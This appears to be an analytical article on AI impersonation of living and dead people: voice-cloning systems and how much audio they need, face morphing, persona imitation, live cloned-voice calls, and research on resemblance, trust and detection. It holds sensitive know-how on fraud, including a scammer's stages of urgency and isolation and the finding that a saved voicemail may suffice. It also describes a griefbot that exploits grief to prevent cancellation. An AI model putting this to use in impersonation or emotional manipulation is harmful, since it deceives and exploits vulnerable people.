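# AI Persuasion Through Impersonating Trusted or Deceased People

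## What is copied when AI impersonates a person, and how

AI impersonation is the use of generated speech, images or text to present a message as coming from a real person, living or dead, who did not produce it. Software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, animate their face from a photograph, and imitate their writing style from old messages. Fraudsters use copied voices in phone calls, companies sell chatbots that simulate dead relatives, and families and campaigners have used AI recreations of dead people to address judges and voters.

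If a stranger phones a woman at home, says there has been a car accident and asks her to transfer £2,000 within the hour, she will very likely hang up. If she hears the same words in her daughter's voice, she will probably stay on the line, and she may pay. The sum, the story and the deadline are the same in both calls, so the difference in her reactions comes from who seems to be speaking. The story and the deadline also have some effect, though, and it is hard to say how much of the result comes from them and how much from the apparent speaker.

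### Persuasion, deception and the source effect

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through a message. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons they could weigh, so a person can be manipulated without being deceived. For example, a widower might pay monthly for a griefbot, a chatbot that simulates a dead person, to talk with a simulation of his wife that he knows is software. If he tries to cancel and receives a plea not to leave her again, the plea exploits his grief instead of giving him a reason to stay, even though he is not deceived about who is speaking.

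*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) adopts a narrower test for a "dark pattern", or manipulative design: the designer must intend to persuade, the resulting action must serve the persuader and not the user, and the method must be deceptive and covert. The call in the daughter's voice meets all three conditions, but the widower's griefbot arguably fails the last because he knows he is talking to an AI. The test is therefore too narrow for this subject, where much of the audience knows about the copy.

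Impersonation is disclosed when the audience knows it is dealing with a copy, as with most griefbots, and undisclosed when it does not, as in a scam call. In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts (2025) distinguishes the operator, who uses the system; the target, whose characteristics it imitates; and the audience, who perceives its output. "Target" here does not mean the victim, as it does in ordinary talk about fraud. In a scam call, the operator, target, and audience are three different people. A man who uploads his late father's messages and then chats with the result is both operator and audience, an arrangement Bukingolts calls contained. Contained impersonation is almost necessarily disclosed. When someone else operates the copy, disclosure depends on the operator's honesty or on a law requiring it.

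The source effect is the change in persuasion caused by who seems to be speaking, with the message held fixed. For the two telephone calls it is a subtraction:

source effect = share who pay when the daughter seems to speak − share who pay when a stranger seems to speak

If 14 women in 100 paid in the first case and 5 in 100 in the second (both figures are invented), the source effect would be 9 percentage points. Measuring it properly requires a careful comparison. Kuch and colleagues had participants rate the same virtual character speaking the same text, once with a voice clone of someone they knew and once with a clone of an unknown voice. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Using clones for both voices matters because, if the unknown voice had been a natural recording, any difference in ratings could have come from the clone's artificial sound. Keeping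 the message the same is harder, because "Mum, it's me" makes no sense from a stranger. An experimenter has to choose wording that suits either speaker, and loses some of what would make a real call effective.

### Four steps from the copy to the action

AI impersonation leads from a recording of a person to an action, such as a bank transfer, in four steps. First, someone makes the copy. Second, the audience accepts it as the person or, if the copy is disclosed, plays along. Third, the audience extends its trust in the real person to the copy. Fourth, the audience takes the action.

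Kuch and colleagues distinguish three effects that a familiar voice might have. It may only call up the listener's memories of the speaker (identity activation), it may shift some judgments of the speaker onto whatever is using the voice (trait transfer), or it may lead the listener to respond to the copy much as they would to the whole person (person reconstruction). Each effect can occur without the next. In their study, participants often recognised the voice but transferred few traits. Participants also knew that they were judging a virtual character, so they could recognise the voice without believing that its owner was speaking.

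The invented figures above show why the steps need to be measured separately. Suppose 60 of 100 women accept the voice as their daughter's and a fifth of them pay, which makes 12. The other 40, who have doubts, pay at the stranger's rate of 5%, which adds 2, for the total of 14. If a better clone raises acceptance from 60 to 80, the total becomes 16 plus 1, or 17. Twenty more women accept the voice but only three more pay, so a listening test alone gives little information about losses.

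Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, divides the process more finely, into an eight-stage model of fraud that comes from a practitioner, not from experiments. To make the copy, the attacker collects material on the person to be impersonated, reconstructs how that person communicates, and synthesises the voice or face. The attacker then arranges the channels (an email, then a video call, then private messages), applies triggers such as authority and urgency, and shortens the time the victim has to check. The victim complies, and the attacker launders the money and makes further demands. The middle stages depend largely on what the attacker says, and a demand for secrecy and speed puts pressure on a victim whoever makes it. Ashraf's model has no separate stage for trust carrying over from a real person and was not meant for disclosed copies, so the coarser four steps are better for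 comparing a scam call with a griefbot.

### The voice

A voice-cloning system has two main parts. An encoder turns a recording of the person into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the speaker, and a generator produces new speech from that list and a written text. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes one such system from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. Its encoder compresses a clip of any length into a list of fixed length. One network uses the list and the text to predict a series of speech tokens, each representing a brief stretch of sound. A second network uses the tokens and the original recording to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A third network converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

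The encoder captures the voice and not the words because of how it was trained. Wang and colleagues used pairs of different utterances by the same speaker. The encoder received one, and the generator had to produce the other. Since the words differed, the first recording could help only through what stays constant in a speaker, so the encoder learned to keep that. The system was trained on about 500,000 hours of speech in 14 languages. Nearly all of its information about how people talk therefore comes from people other than the target, and the target's clip only has to single out one voice among the many possible ones. This is why a short clip can be enough, and why a clone can speak a language that its target never learned.

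The generator can also receive the whole recorded clip with a transcript and continue as though the same person were still talking, or receive the clip as a sequence of sound tokens without a transcript. Both methods preserve more of the person's rhythm and style than a single list does, though the gain may be small. In the English tests by Wang and colleagues, continuing from a transcribed clip raised similarity to the speaker from 0.700 to 0.715 but produced slightly more wrong words.

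A voice clone can copy a person's delivery as well as the sound of their voice. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, built an encoder that compresses a recording into eight lists of 768 numbers, and tested it on people who had read the same passage in several styles. When the recording was of fast reading, new sentences in the cloned voice were 7.0% shorter in duration than when it was of normal reading. Slow reading made them 13.4% longer, and a high-pitched recording raised their pitch by about six semitones. A clone therefore resembles the person as they sounded in one particular recording, which may not be how a relative remembers them.

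The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines for this purpose as the cosine between the speaker embeddings of the real and the generated audio. For two lists of numbers a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take embeddings of only two numbers, (3, 4) for the real voice and (4, 3) for the clone. The sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For another speaker with the embedding (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0 and so is the similarity. A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction.

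Even two genuine recordings of the same speaker score well below 1. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 such pairs and found a mean of 0.66, with half of the pairs between 0.57 and 0.76. For pairs from different speakers, the mean was 0.09. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, clones from eight set-ups scored between 0.63 and 0.76 in English, so they were about as close to the original clip as one genuine recording is to another. This comparison somewhat favors the clones, because they were made from the same clip they were scored against, which also carries the sound of the microphone and room. Scores from different encoders are also not on the same scale, and none of them measures whether a human listener accepts the voice.

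### How much audio a clone needs

The figure most people have heard for how much recorded speech is needed to copy a voice is three seconds. It goes back to VALL-E, a system from 2023, and Kim and colleagues still cited it in 2025. Such systems can produce a recognisable copy from three seconds of speech, but longer clips produce better copies. Four tests from 2026 varied the length of the clip. Ma and colleagues tested 30 speakers, and Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, in *Alania-2*, tested four speakers of Turkish. *MambaVoiceCloning* reports listeners' ratings of similarity, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* covers a model that generates video with sound.

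| Test | Measure | Result by length of clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Cosine similarity | 0.378 at 3 s, 0.448 at 6 s, 0.518 at 12 s, 0.569 at 24 s |
| Saygili and colleagues | Cosine similarity (another encoder) | 0.56 at 5 s, 0.64–0.67 at 20–30 s |
| *MambaVoiceCloning* | Mean listener rating | 3.87 at 2 s, 3.94 at 4 s, 4.02 at 6 s, 4.03 at 8 s |
| *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* | Cosine similarity (another encoder) | Rises up to 4 s, then level |

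The tests disagree about how long a clip can get before more audio stops improving the clone. Some of that disagreement must come from the systems themselves, since an encoder that can hold only a coarse description of a voice will stop benefiting sooner. The result from Ma and colleagues deserves the most weight here. They scored each clone against a separate recording of the speaker, not the clip it had copied, and for all 30 voices, 24 seconds of audio gave a closer match than 3. Besides the eight lists, their system uses a conventional speaker embedding of 192 numbers, which the researchers always computed from the 24-second clip, even when testing shorter ones. A clone made from three seconds alone would probably have scored lower still.

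A few seconds of recorded speech are generally enough to produce a likeness of a voice, and 20 to 30 seconds achieve most of the similarity possible when copying from a single clip. Longer recordings help when the operator trains the system further on that voice. With one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of computing, Saygili and colleagues raised similarity from about 0.65 to 0.77 (their company first requires a live reading by the voice's owner). Even then, adding more audio soon stops helping. For one speaker, a clone trained on 580 seconds scored lower than one trained on 78. A living person who has posted a video has probably published enough speech to be copied, and a saved voicemail may be enough to copy a dead person's voice.

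### The face

Two techniques for copying a face are easy to confuse, and they do different things to a viewer. A morph is an image made by blending two faces in a set proportion. Software lines up the eyes, nose and mouth of the two photographs and then averages them point by point:

blended value = (1 − p) × value in face A + p × value in face B

With p = 0.4, a point with brightness 100 in A and 200 in B has brightness 140 in the morph. The morph is a still picture of someone who does not exist, 40% of the way from A to B. It resembles a real person without being presented as that person, and the viewer may never notice the resemblance.

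Bukingolts distinguishes systems that generate talking video by animating a still picture from systems that transform an existing video. In the first case, a model starts from a photograph and generates frames in which the face moves and speaks. In the second, an actor supplies the movements and expressions, and the model renders them with the target's face. One photograph is enough to start an animation, but it doesn't show how the person smiled or tilted their head, so the model fills in movements like those in its training videos. Sound no longer has to be produced separately, since the system in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* generates the video and a cloned voice together.

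### The manner of speaking

Besides copying a voice and a face, an impersonator needs words for the copy to say. A scammer can write a script, but a copy that holds a conversation needs a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. It produces text by repeatedly calculating how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far, and choosing one. If the person being imitated is famous, the name alone may be enough, because, as Bukingolts explains, models imitate people more accurately the more often those people appear in the training data. A private person hardly appears there, so the operator has to supply samples such as text messages, emails and posts, and can do this in three ways.

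The simplest way to use the person's messages is to put them in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This works at once, but only for as many messages as the prompt can hold. To get around that limit, the operator can use retrieval, which keeps the whole archive in a searchable store. For each new question, the software finds the most relevant passages, commonly by cosine similarity between lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and adds only those to the prompt. Further training on the messages alters the model itself, so that the person's turns of phrase become more probable in everything it writes. Ashraf counts both prompting and further training among the means by which a fraudster can reconstruct a persona.

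With all of these methods, the model can still say things the person never said. Suppose a woman's archive consists of messages about her garden and her grandchildren, and her son asks the griefbot whether he should sell the house, which she never wrote about. The model still generates an answer, one probable word at a time. It uses her tone and her pet name for him, but the advice comes from what people in general have written about selling houses. The technique is meant to do this. Bukingolts defines an imitating model as one that simulates a person's behaviour "in a novel context". If designers keep a griefbot close to the archive, it repeats itself, but if they let it extrapolate, it drifts out of character. Retrieval reduces invention when the archive contains an answer, but does little when it doesn't.

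When AI simulates a persona, the wording of a message is also evidence of who is speaking. A pet name, for example, suggests the speaker's identity, perhaps more strongly than the voice does. An experiment that keeps the wording fixed and changes only the voice will miss the effect of such wording.

### Live conversation in a cloned voice

A voicemail or video message can be prepared in advance, but a phone call requires the caller to respond to the other person. One method is to have a human speak while software converts their speech into the impersonated person's voice in real time. *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime* (Lasa, Alobera and López, 2025) describes such calls in simulated attacks by the security company NCC Group, using a voice model built from minutes of public recordings.

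The other solution needs no human speaker. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversational model from the chip company NVIDIA that listens while it speaks, takes its voice from a short sample and takes its role from a written description. In a standard test, it responded 0.07 seconds after the other person's turn ended and 0.4 seconds after an interruption. Its similarity to the sampled voice was 0.57, or 0.65 in the public version. Human raters gave its dialogue 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.72 for Google's Gemini, a difference within the margin of error. Developers can also build this ability from separate parts. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that sends the opening words of its reply to a voice-cloning synthesiser while still generating the rest, and stops speaking when the user interrupts. The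 synthesiser need not cause a noticeable pause either. In the system by Saygili and colleagues, a clone starts to speak about a tenth of a second after it receives the text, not counting any delay on the telephone network.

Live two-way conversation in a cloned voice is therefore practical in terms of speed, turn-taking and sound, but answering personal questions also requires information about the person being impersonated. Roy and colleagues tested their model on customer service and general questions, where a paragraph of instructions contains most of the information needed. A mother on the telephone can ask what the dog is called or who came to lunch on Sunday, and if the operator hasn't collected that information, the model will make up a plausible answer.

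## How resemblance to a known face changes trust

A copy helps an impersonator only if the audience extends its trust in the real person to the copy. Psychologists have studied this transfer of trust mostly with still photographs. They morph a known face into a stranger's, which changes whom the picture resembles while keeping the rest of the encounter the same. Most viewers don't notice the resemblance, so these experiments measure a subtler effect than that of recognizing a daughter's voice on the phone.

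### Blends with the viewer's own face

In 2002, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine published an influential early experiment in which participants played a trust game on a computer. In such a game, the player either takes a small, certain payment or lets a partner divide a larger sum, which the partner may share fairly or mostly keep. DeBruine showed the partners as morphed faces, some of which included the participant's own face. According to *Facing the truth*, a McMaster University press release, participants trusted their partner more than two-thirds of the time when the face resembled their own, but only half the time when it was unfamiliar. Control participants, whose own faces were not in the pictures, trusted all the partners about equally, so the faces that resembled the original participants did not simply look more honest to everyone.

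Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues applied the method to politics in 2008. *A Tiger and a President* (Tanner and Maeng, 2012) summarises their experiments, which used pictures that blended 60% of a candidate's face with 40% of the participant's. No participants detected their own face. People from outside Florida preferred candidates for Florida governor whose pictures contained some of their own features. With the well-known presidential candidates of 2004, the blend shifted the opinions of independents and weak partisans but had no effect on strong partisans. A slight resemblance therefore seems to matter only to people who have not made up their minds.

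The data may not fully support that reading. Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) point out in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* that only one of the voter experiments found a general preference for the self-resembling candidate. In the others, the effect appeared only for some voters or candidates, and these patterns did not reliably recur. The difference between weak and strong partisans is one such pattern and could be partly due to chance.

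Giang and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 58 students played an investment game with 40 partners. Half of the partners' faces contained 40% of the student's own face, and the other half contained 40% of another student's. In each round the student invested 15 or 30 cents, and the partner either matched the sum or cheated. Resemblance had no significant effect on investments (p = .87), later ratings of likability (p = .22) or guesses about who had cooperated (p = .41). Faint blends don't explain this result, because outside raters thought the students and their morphs looked more closely related than real parents and children did, and the students themselves later recognised the self-resembling faces better than the others. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people had invested more with partners whose faces were likeable.

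The results probably differ from DeBruine's because the faces varied in more ways than resemblance. In most of her later studies, participants saw several versions of one averaged face side by side and picked the most trustworthy, so even a tiny preference could decide the answer. Giang and colleagues showed different real faces one at a time, and the ordinary differences between people may have outweighed any effect of resemblance. Their experiment could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

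### Strangers with a trace of Woods or Bush

A person's own face is both similar and extremely familiar to them, so these experiments can't show whether similarity or familiarity produces trust. Robin Tanner and Ahreum Maeng, marketing researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separated the two by using celebrities, who are familiar to viewers but seldom look like them. They blended 35% of the face of the golfer Tiger Woods, or of George W. Bush, into a photograph of an unknown man. Because blending tends to make faces more attractive, the control picture contained 35% of another unknown man of similar age and looks. In pretests with 75 and 66 people, participants rated the celebrity and control blends equally attractive.

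Participants looked at one face and rated it on instinct. Tanner and Maeng then asked whether anything about the face was odd, whether it reminded them of anyone they knew, and whether it looked like anyone famous. In study 1, 22% of each group said the face reminded them of someone, but nobody identified Woods. No participant in any of the studies recognised the celebrity.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Celebrity blend | Control blend |
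|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Woods | 109 students | Trustworthiness, −5 to +5 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| Repeat of study 1 | 35 MBA students | Trustworthiness, 1 to 10 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 2A, Bush | 179 students | Trustworthiness, −5 to +5 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| 2B, Bush | 397 members of an online panel | Seconds to solve "approach" anagrams | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| 3, Woods, September 2009 | 167 students | Likelihood of buying, −5 to +5 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
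| 3, Woods, December 2009 | 152 students | Likelihood of buying, −5 to +5 | −0.11 | 1.02 |

The MBA students also liked the Woods blend more (5.3 against 3.8) but did not think it more athletic (7.1 against 7.4). If they had unconsciously drawn on what they knew about Woods, they should have rated the blend as more athletic, although some of them may not consider golfers athletic. Their ratings of trust and liking were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of .96, so they seem to have carried over a general good impression rather than a belief about honesty.

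Study 2A added a third group, who saw the original photograph with nothing blended in. They rated its trustworthiness 1.27, almost the same as the control blend, so the gap came from Bush's face raising trust, not from the control face lowering it. Afterwards the participants rated the trustworthiness of six celebrities, including Bush. Among those who had seen the Bush blend, trust in the blended stranger was unrelated to trust in Bush (a correlation of .07).

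This result is hard to explain if trust in a person passes to their likeness. Tanner and Maeng propose that the brain keeps a coarse reaction to each known person, an inclination to approach or avoid, which can differ from a considered opinion. A student might distrust Bush's word and still associate a president with safety. The researchers admit that they are speculating about why Bush in particular would attract people.

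They used anagrams to test for the approach reaction. Members of an online panel unscrambled nine words displayed beneath a blended face. Three of the words related to approaching, such as "advance" and "adventure", and six did not. People who saw the Bush blend solved the approach words 2.7 seconds faster than people who saw the control blend, while both groups took about 15 seconds on the other words. The test doesn't ask for an opinion, but it is fragile because each person's averages covered only the words they had solved, including at most three approach words, and the analysis left out 45 people who had solved too few.

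For study 3, Tanner and Maeng blended Tiger Woods's face into a picture of a salesman and asked students how likely they would be to buy from him. They happened to collect half the answers in the last week of September 2009 and half in the second week of December, when a scandal over Woods's extramarital affairs filled the news. The Woods salesman's rating fell by about 1.6 points between the two dates, while the control salesman's stayed the same. The pictures had not changed, so neither the shape of Woods's face nor his expression can account for the drop.

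### Kinship, ease of processing or a stored feeling

Kinship is one of three competing explanations for these findings. Relatives share genes and tend to look alike, so evolution may have equipped people to trust and help those who resemble them. A later experiment by DeBruine fits this explanation. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* reports that students judged look-alikes trustworthy but turned them down for short-term relationships. If students had simply liked look-alikes more, both judgments should have risen, whereas a cue to kinship should raise trust and reduce sexual interest.

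Kinship can't explain why students trusted a stranger whose face contained a trace of Woods's or Bush's, since hardly any of them could be related to either man. It also doesn't easily explain why Giang and colleagues found no effect with morphs that looked like close family. However, McMaster University reports that DeBruine found no extra trust in faces blended with celebrities such as Ben Affleck and Sarah Michelle Gellar. This contradicts Tanner and Maeng's result, unless the participants felt little about those actors or a choice in a game is harder to shift than a rating. Neither set of experiments shows which explanation is right.

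The Woods scandal is strong evidence against another possible explanation, ease of processing. People come to like almost anything they see repeatedly, apparently because familiar things take less mental effort to perceive and they mistake that ease for liking. If this explained the effect, a known face would raise trust no matter whose it was. But in December 2009 students had seen even more pictures of Woods than in September, so they should have processed his features more easily, yet they became less willing to buy from the Woods salesman. Ease of processing also doesn't explain why the Bush blend should speed up approach words but not other words. *Guilty by mere similarity* describes a more controlled test, in which people's automatic reactions to strangers matched their reactions to the known faces the strangers resembled, whether good or bad. Familiarity may still make people slightly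 warmer toward a face, but an existing dislike outweighs this.

The remaining explanation is that the resemblance brings back feelings about the particular person the face resembles. Psychologists call this transference when the person is someone close. Kraus and Chen (2010), in *Facial-Feature Resemblance Elicits the Transference Effect*, told participants that they were about to meet someone whose features resembled those of a person important to them. Participants judged the newcomer in line with their view of that person. They also described themselves more as they are around that person. But participants had chosen the look-alikes themselves from a set of photographs, and they may have picked faces they already liked.

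Günaydin, Zayas and colleagues (2012), in *I like you but I don't know why*, removed that problem by making the look-alikes with software. They recruited couples and blended the face of each person's partner, at 50%, with the faces of 12 strangers. They blended another 12 strangers with the partner of a different participant. Each face appeared for half a second, and the 57 participants answered yes or no to questions such as whether the person was trustworthy. Women judged the faces that resembled their partner 0.87 standard deviations more favourably, while men showed little difference (0.12). The effect in women held after the researchers excluded the 14 participants, nine of them women, who had noticed a resemblance. The effect was also stronger in people who were happier in their relationships. Since all the couples had been together for at least a year, this suggests that it comes from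 feelings about the partner rather than familiarity. The sex difference may not be reliable, because Kraus and Chen found none.

Researchers can also create the feeling in the laboratory. In *Generalization of Affective Learning About Faces to Perceptually Similar Faces*, Verosky and Todorov (2010) had participants learn good, neutral or bad things about unfamiliar people, then evaluate strangers' faces blended with 20% or 35% of those people's faces. Participants rated blends with "good" faces above blends with "bad" ones, and the difference was larger at 35%, although they could not tell the blends from ordinary new faces. Neither kinship nor long exposure explains this effect, since the participants had never seen any of the people before. In a later paper, *When physical similarity matters*, Verosky and Todorov found that the effect persists when people are mentally busy and when they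 are told to ignore the similarity.

Other researchers have since replicated the basic result in a 2024 brain-imaging experiment, *Acquisition and generalization of emotional and neural responses to faces*, in which learned feelings spread to the face most similar to the original. *Young children learn first impressions of faces through social referencing* reports no such spread in children aged five to seven, but that study blended four faces together, which may have erased the features that made each one recognisable.

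A stored feeling therefore explains more of the findings than either rival explanation does. The missing correlation with trust in Bush is a weaker objection than it seems, because only about 60 people saw the Bush blend, too few to detect a modest link. The observed correlation of .07 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.2 to .3.

### How large the effect is, and how certain

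The size of the effect in study 1 follows from the reported t-value of 2.2, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. For two groups of 54 and 55 people (Tanner and Maeng don't give the split),

effect size = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.2 × √(1/54 + 1/55) ≈ 0.42

The Woods blend raised trust by about 0.42 standard deviations. A random person who saw the blend would give a higher trust rating than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.80, which is from almost no effect to a large one. Even if 0.42 were the true effect, a repeat with 109 people would reach statistical significance only about six times in ten. The Bush study gives a similar estimate, close to 0.5, with stronger statistical support (p < .01).

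Several of the other results are only just significant. Five of the seven tests most important to the paper's argument have p-values between about .03 and .07. These are trust in study 1, trust and liking among the MBA students, and the two main comparisons in the anagram study. When researchers study a real effect with enough participants to detect it 80% of the time, roughly three in four of their significant results should fall below .01. Here, two of the six significant results do. With so few tests, this could be due to chance, but it could also be due to some failed comparisons going unreported. Most of the trust ratings also depended on one photograph of one stranger, whereas Günaydin and colleagues used 24 faces.

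Study 3 has the strongest test in the paper (p of about .001), but the result comes almost entirely from the decline after the scandal. Tanner and Maeng don't test the September gap separately. If we again assume groups of equal size, their figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.0 for the 0.42-point advantage before the scandal, so the true advantage could be zero. The 1.13-point disadvantage in December is well outside the range expected by chance. The study is good evidence that people avoid buying from someone who faintly resembles a disgraced man, but it gives little support to the effect an impersonator needs, which is that people buy more from someone who resembles an admired one.

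Tanner and Maeng's statement that timing had no overall effect also does not match the means. The average rating across both salesmen fell from 1.25 to about 0.46. In groups of similar size, a fall that large should be about as significant as the result they emphasize. Perhaps their test compared the two dates only for the control face, whose ratings did not change.

Faces also have less influence when people have better information. Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012), in *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, found that players invested 42% more money with partners who looked trustworthy when they had only the face to judge by. When players also knew how their partners had behaved before, the difference fell to 6%. The experiment used trustworthy-looking strangers and did not test resemblance to anyone, but the effect of a faint resemblance would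 presumably shrink in the same way.

Whether trusting a face leads people to accept what it says is less well tested. The National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?* describes an experiment that attached a persuasive message to a photograph secretly blended with the reader's own face. Readers did not penalize self-interested sources who resembled them. But the direct effect was on the reader's attitude to the source, so resemblance may make people more forgiving of a selfish speaker without making the argument itself more convincing.

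### Faces made entirely by software

Since these experiments, software has become able to generate photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people could not tell generated portraits from photographs and rated the generated ones as more trustworthy. This is probably because generators tend to produce regular, average-looking faces, which people find attractive. Scammers already use such portraits as profile pictures.

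Differences in attractiveness can confound comparisons between faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that paired job candidates' profiles with real or generated faces. Raters scored the generated faces 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the real ones 2.99, so any advantage for the generated faces could have come from their looks. But participants advanced 84.8% of the candidates with generated faces to interview and 82.5% of those with real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Startling similarity*, a 2017 experiment, found that people rated blends with famous faces as slightly more pleasant, possibly because the famous people were better-looking.

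Viewers' beliefs about a picture's origin may matter more than its actual origin. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity in 30 people as they viewed real and generated faces with a correct label, a wrong label or none. Responses to real and generated faces did not differ, but the labels changed the responses, and wrong labels produced signs that viewers were re-evaluating the face. In earlier work they describe, the usual early emotional response to a smile was largely absent when people believed that a real photograph was AI-generated. All of these pictures showed strangers, so the experiments measured trust in generated faces in general and did not test how much trust would carry over to a generated picture of someone's own sister.

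### A hidden trace and an open likeness

A 35% blend influences viewers without their knowledge. Nobody who looked at the salesman thought of Woods, so nobody could ask whether Woods was relevant to buying from him. An impersonator, by contrast, wants the audience to recognise the person at once. Recognition brings back specific memories and obligations as well as a vague good feeling, and it gives the audience a reason to believe what the speaker says about an accident or a bank account. It also makes doubt possible, because someone who thinks "that's my daughter" can then wonder whether it really is.

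Recognition also makes flaws noticeable. PsyPost's *A recognizable face can destroy the beauty in averageness effect* describes an experiment by Jamin Halberstadt and colleagues, who blended the faces of Dutch celebrities and of New Zealand celebrities and showed the blends to nearly 120 students in the two countries. Blends usually look better than the faces that go into them, but students who could identify the celebrities found the blends less attractive than the originals, presumably because they looked like known people with something wrong. Moving likenesses can also seem wrong. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in artificial agents, includes an experiment by Weisman and Peña in which 228 people heard a persuasive message from a talking avatar with their own face, from one with a stranger's face, or from a voice alone. The avatar with the listener's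 own face was the eeriest of the three. The avatars were made with consumer animation software and would look crude beside current video, so a better copy might not have the same effect.

The two kinds of likeness can produce opposite patterns. In the face experiments, a feeling carries over without recognition, while listeners in Kuch and colleagues' study of cloned voices recognised the voice but transferred few traits. For both reasons, 0.4 standard deviations is a poor guide to the effect of a full copy. An undisclosed copy that the audience believes could have a far larger effect, since people would be trusting the person and not a stranger with familiar features. A disclosed copy, or one with visible flaws, could have a smaller or even negative effect.

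## Whether a cloned voice passes for the person, and whether it is trusted

An impersonator using a cloned voice needs listeners to believe the voice is the real person's, and then to trust it as they trust that person. Researchers have tested whether listeners believe the voice is real far more often than whether they trust it, and mostly with listeners who had never met the speaker.

### Judging whether two clips have one speaker

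Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using two recordings of each person. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The words in the two clips always differed, and the researchers did not mention that some of the voices might be synthetic.

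The median listener answered "same person" on 100% of trials when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, 83% when one clip was a clone, and 11% when the clips came from two different people. For the different-person trials, the researchers paired each speaker with the most similar-sounding of the 219 other people in the collection, so a clone sounds much more like its target than even the closest of those people does. A clone is still not a perfect substitute, since 59% of listeners never doubted a genuine pair and only 27% never doubted a pair containing a clone.

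The 83% is a share of trials for a typical listener, with clips that averaged about five seconds, so it doesn't mean that 83% of people would accept a clone throughout a phone call. A longer call gives the listener more chances to notice something odd, but longer clips in this test made people more likely to answer "same person" across genuine and cloned pairs combined.

### Ability and tendency

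Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether a single clip was real or AI-generated. These listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% for guessing. A listener can therefore recognise whose voice it is and still tell, a little better than chance, that it is AI-generated.

A percentage correct combines the listener's ability to hear a difference with their tendency to give one particular answer when unsure. Someone who answers "human" every time gets every real voice right and every clone wrong without hearing any difference at all. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two:

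ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

tendency: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, and F is the share of synthetic voices that they call human. The function z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If d′ is 0, listeners cannot tell the voices apart. A negative c means that they lean towards "human", and a positive c towards "AI". For Barrington and colleagues, H is 67.4% and F is 39.2%, which gives d′ = 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72 and c = −0.09. Their listeners therefore had some ability to tell the voices apart and barely leaned towards either answer.

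Three other studies allow the same comparison. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, had 50 people in Britain judge 40 human voices and 40 clones of them. They repeated the test with another 50 people and added 40 AI voices that copied nobody. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, used clones of four television newsreaders. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from 138 speech systems, and compared the results with results from the same game in 2021. Their synthetic clips were not limited to clones of particular people.

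| Test | Real voices called human | Synthetic voices called human | Ability (d′) | Tendency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 72.7% | 27.1% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 70% | 37% | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
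| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices added | 72% | 70% | 0.13 | −0.65 |

Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each listener and averaged them. The other values follow from group averages and are approximate.

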